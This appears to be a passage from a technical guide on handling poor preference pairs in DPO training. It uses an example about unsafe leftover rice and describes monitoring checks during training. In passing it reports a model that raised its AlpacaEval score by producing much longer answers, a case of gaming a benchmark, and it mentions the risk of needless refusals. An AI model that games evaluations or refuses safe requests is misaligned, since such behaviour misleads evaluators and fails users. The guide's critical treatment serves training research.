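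Even a large gap between two poor responses is a poor reason to keep the pair if moving from the worse response to the better one does not lead towards a good answer, as with the two guides to reading a partner's messages.

### One prompt, four options

Suppose someone writes, "I left cooked rice on the counter overnight. Can I still eat it?" One response says yes, if you reheat it until it steams, and the other says yes, because rice keeps for several days at room temperature. A judge who has to choose picks the first, but both are dangerous because bacteria in the rice can produce a toxin that reheating does not destroy.

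Suppose also that the model has a 50% chance of answering that the rice should be thrown away, a 30% chance of answering that it should be reheated, and a 20% chance of answering that it keeps for days. These are the probabilities of G, B and W in the earlier example, so the same simplified calculation applies, with one logit for each kind of answer. The table shows the result of one small training run under each option. The runs differ in strength, so only the directions of the changes are comparable.

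| Option | Throw it away | Reheat it | Keeps for days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Keep the pair and use DPO | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Drop the pair | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Repair it: "throw it away" over "reheat it" | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Record that both are bad and lower both | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Keeping the pair teaches the model to recommend reheating. Dropping it does no harm, but the model still gives dangerous advice half the time. With an accurate reward model, fDPO would discard the pair at the first check at least half the time, because it would do so whenever the model's new sample was the correct answer.

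Repair here can be a short edit saying that the rice is unsafe even after reheating, and why. Recording that both answers are bad has no effect on ordinary DPO, so the last row applies only to a loss that lowers the probability of each response separately. As with KTO, lowering both works only if the model already gives the right answer fairly often. Otherwise, repair would be the better choice.

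Keeping the pair would be reasonable for a model that rarely produced advice to reheat and often produced the claim that rice keeps for days, like the second model in the earlier example.

### Checks during training

Before training, a team can sample several responses from the model to each of a few hundred prompts, then have the same judge score these and the chosen responses without knowing which is which. The share of chosen responses that score below the model's average shows how much of the dataset is poor for this model. The team should repeat the comparison at later checkpoints. People should also rate a sample, in case the judge prefers one source for its style.

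During training, the team should log changes in the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately, since the margin can grow while both fall. Plotting pairs with good chosen responses apart from pairs with poor ones also helps, because a fall in the chosen log-probability is a clear warning only in the first group. These curves cannot replace an evaluation, since D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that they looked very similar for the revised pairs and for the pairs with new GPT-4-turbo answers, even though the two sets gave very different results.

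The team can see where the probability went only by sampling new answers. They can do this at every checkpoint with a fixed set of prompts, and sort the answers into kinds such as correct, wrong, unsafe and needlessly refused. The prompts should include safe requests that sound dangerous, or a model like the one trained with SafeDPO will look flawless. Someone should also read the answers. In one of the runs by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 1.9 points while the average response grew by about 10,000 characters, which anyone reading a few answers would have noticed. For the rice question, twenty new answers per checkpoint would be enough to tell whether the model was moving towards throwing the rice away or reheating it.
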